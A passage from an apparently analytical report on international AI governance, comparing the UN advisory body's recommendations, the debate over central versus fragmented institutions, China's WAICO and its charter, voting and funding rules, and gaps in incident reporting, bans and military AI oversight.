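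The final report, published in September 2024, was more modest. Its seven recommendations were a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network for training, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. None would have power over a company or a state. The members considered recommending an international AI agency but decided against it at that time. They thought states might need an institution able to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and concentrated.

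That condition is useful but vague, since the members did not define how serious the risks would have to be. The intrusions of 2026 come closer to meeting it than anything known in 2024, though the harm was still small. The signatories of Norway and Finland's September Call asked UN members only to explore a new institution, so they seem to have judged that it was almost time for an agency.

The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue came from these recommendations, the clearest case of a proposal becoming an institution. The General Assembly drew directly on the advisory body's report, but the 2023 paper's part is uncertain.

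### One central body or many

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked in 2020 whether AI needed a single central organisation or whether many separate ones could govern it. Separate organisations would form a regime complex, a term Robert Keohane and David Victor used in 2011 for climate governance, where the UN treaty exists alongside smaller clubs, development banks and the ozone agreements.

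Cihon and his co-authors find that a central body would have more political weight. It would also save effort, which matters most to small countries that cannot send experts to many meetings. But it might be slow to react and hard to reform. It would also struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership, since stricter rules give some governments a reason to stay out.

They were undecided about forum shopping, in which a state chooses whichever body suits it best. A company's home government might use it to avoid a strict standard, but a poor country might use it to get round an organisation that ignores its needs. They concluded that the result depends on the design, and that locking in a bad central body could be worse than having none. They expected fragmentation to last for the time being and wanted people to watch whether the separate bodies began to organise themselves.

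In 2024 Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment argued that a regime complex was the realistic prospect, because governments were unlikely to agree on one institution for a technology with so many uses. Events have supported that forecast. One drawback of a regime complex is uneven participation. The UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none.

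The 2023 paper is compatible with either arrangement, but Ho and colleagues mostly consider each organisation separately. Apart from using the Governance Organization's rules to determine who may join the Collaborative, they say little about what should happen when two bodies disagree. This had become a practical problem by 2026, because China had founded its own organisation.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

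In June 2026 Guey and colleagues gave WAICO one point out of five for institutional development. It gained a charter on 16 July, when representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai with Guterres present, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of the month, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. The full list is in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November Xinhua put the total at 38.

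None of WAICO's first 29 members belongs to the G7 or the EU, as The Business Times' *Waico* points out, and neither do the eight that joined later. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for European standards bodies, repeats a Chinese estimate that these 37 members cover nearly half of the world's land and population. But national population figures add up to only about two-fifths of the world's people. Most members are in Asia and Africa, and India is not a member.

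Magliveras (2026), a law professor at the University of the Aegean, analyses the agreement article by article. A Council of all members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council tries for consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, provided two-thirds of all members attend. Magliveras mentions no extra votes for the countries that pay most. China has other sources of influence, since it hosts the headquarters and makes the best models of any member.

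With 29 members, 20 would have to attend, and 14 votes would carry a decision if all 20 voted. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just under two-thirds of 20.) He worries more about the organisation's early days, because the agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. With three members, two could meet and decide for the whole organisation. China ratified first. The Russian government adopted the agreement in November, Vesti.ru reported, and its decree took effect on 26 November. Klerk.ru gives that as the date the agreement itself takes effect, but China and Russia account for only two of the three ratifications needed.

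WAICO's members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into classes, and the Council may also consider how rich they are. WAICO can also earn money from joint projects and accept money from companies and individuals, if the Council approves the gift and it does not distort WAICO's purposes. A developer that wanted its products to become standard in 38 countries would have a reason to donate.

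WAICO's origins owe nothing visible to the 2023 paper. Guterres called it a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi Jinping put forward in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Li Qiang's proposal came with a thirteen-point action plan, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes. It is therefore a good test of whether the paper's categories describe an organisation that other people designed for their own reasons. The four models do not describe it well, because WAICO would do a little of what three of them do. The eight functions work better:

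| Function | What WAICO's agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Safety research | Joint science and technology in general |
| Building consensus | Yes, on policy among members |
| Developing frontier AI | No, though it encourages shared open-source work |
| Distributing access | Yes, its main task |
| Setting standards | Partly, by aligning members' rules and technical standards |
| Supporting implementation | Partly, through training and shared practices |
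| Monitoring compliance | No |
| Controlling inputs | No |

The agreement lists safety among its purposes but provides no way to check it. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary by a body of mostly former Soviet communications authorities, names technical standards, compatible systems and open-source software as the main functions. Such standards help products work together and may also help Chinese companies sell them. SESEC asks whether an open organisation will in practice lead members to adopt Chinese-led standards.

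WAICO has an advantage in providing access that the Frontier AI Collaborative would lack. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, one of the most capable models in the world, just before the Shanghai conference. Anyone can download and adapt the model, so a hospital in Senegal that keeps a copy would not lose it because of a decision in Washington or Beijing, the way Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in June. China also plans about 5,000 training places through regional groups.

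China could stop sharing its models. Chatham House cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreign users should still be able to download their models. If downloads ended, members would keep the models they already had but fall behind as newer ones appeared. None of the functions Magliveras lists would oblige China to keep sharing. Access to open models is WAICO's best service to poorer countries, but it also makes another of the paper's functions, control of inputs, nearly impossible.

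Cihon and his co-authors asked whether separate bodies would organise themselves, and WAICO gives mixed evidence. Caixin Global (2026) reports that it operates outside the UN system, but its agreement calls for it to promote convergence with the UN's work and cooperate with other organisations. Magliveras thinks that if WAICO produced binding rules, the UN could hardly leave it out of its own discussions. Binding rules seem a long way off, since the functions he lists involve aligning rules rather than making them.

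The memberships overlap more than talk of rival blocs suggests. Kenya is a founding member of both WAICO and the network of AI safety institutes, and its president or prime minister signed the September Call. South Africa belongs to WAICO and backed the Call. Kenya could bring the institutes' methods for testing models to WAICO, where few other members have such experience. It could also use one group's offers to get better terms from the other, a kind of forum shopping that might help a poorer country.

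### Emergencies, bans and armed forces

None of the paper's eight functions covers emergency response. Guidance on incidents could come under standards, and the Governance Organization might collect reports, but neither would provide an emergency contact who can be reached at any hour. The Medicare breach showed the need for such a contact, when OpenAI sent its warning to a public inbox.

People who cite the IAEA rarely mention a precedent from nuclear safety. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation. By September states had agreed on a convention that requires governments to immediately notify any country that a release might reach, and to say what happened, when and where. It took effect in October. States could agree on a short treaty about warnings this quickly, even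 during the Cold War, because no state had to accept inspectors or give up a weapon.

For an AI version, countries would first have to require their developers to report incidents quickly, because private companies run most AI agents, whereas the Soviet state ran Chernobyl. Belfield's decision to begin with national rules therefore looks sound here. The hotline between Washington and Beijing, the September Call and the Paris Call each cover part of the problem, but none requires a company to report within a fixed number of hours.

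Bans are also missing from the list. Engineers can settle how to test a model, but only governments can forbid everyone from building a certain kind of system, and they would want proof that others obey. Ho and colleagues could still reply that a ban is a strict standard. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. Its signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. MAGIC goes further and would ban advanced AI outside one laboratory.

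Governments can agree more easily to ban a use of AI than a level of ability. Most could promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons, since no leader wants to give up that decision. A promise never to build a system that could escape human control is harder to keep honestly, because developers disagree about which systems could.

The widest gap is in rules for military AI. Ho and colleagues consider offering AI to countries that restrict its military use, but none of their proposed organisations would write or check rules for armed forces. Later designers mostly excluded the subject on purpose. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme covers only civilian AI, the UN panel may study only non-military uses, and WAICO's agreement limits it to the civilian domain. WAICO therefore has no mandate to act against the use of AI in war, although Iranian officials raised the subject at its first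 summit in Beijing. They condemned such use by the United States and Israel and urged countries to act against it, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

Governments do discuss military AI elsewhere. The General Assembly has passed several resolutions on it, and states negotiate about autonomous weapons in Geneva under a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons. The Geneva talks run by consensus, so one large military power can block a ban. They focus on weapons that choose their own targets. Neither these talks nor the civilian bodies cover a general model that plans a cyberattack for an army, although its developer may sell nearly the same model to hospitals and banks.
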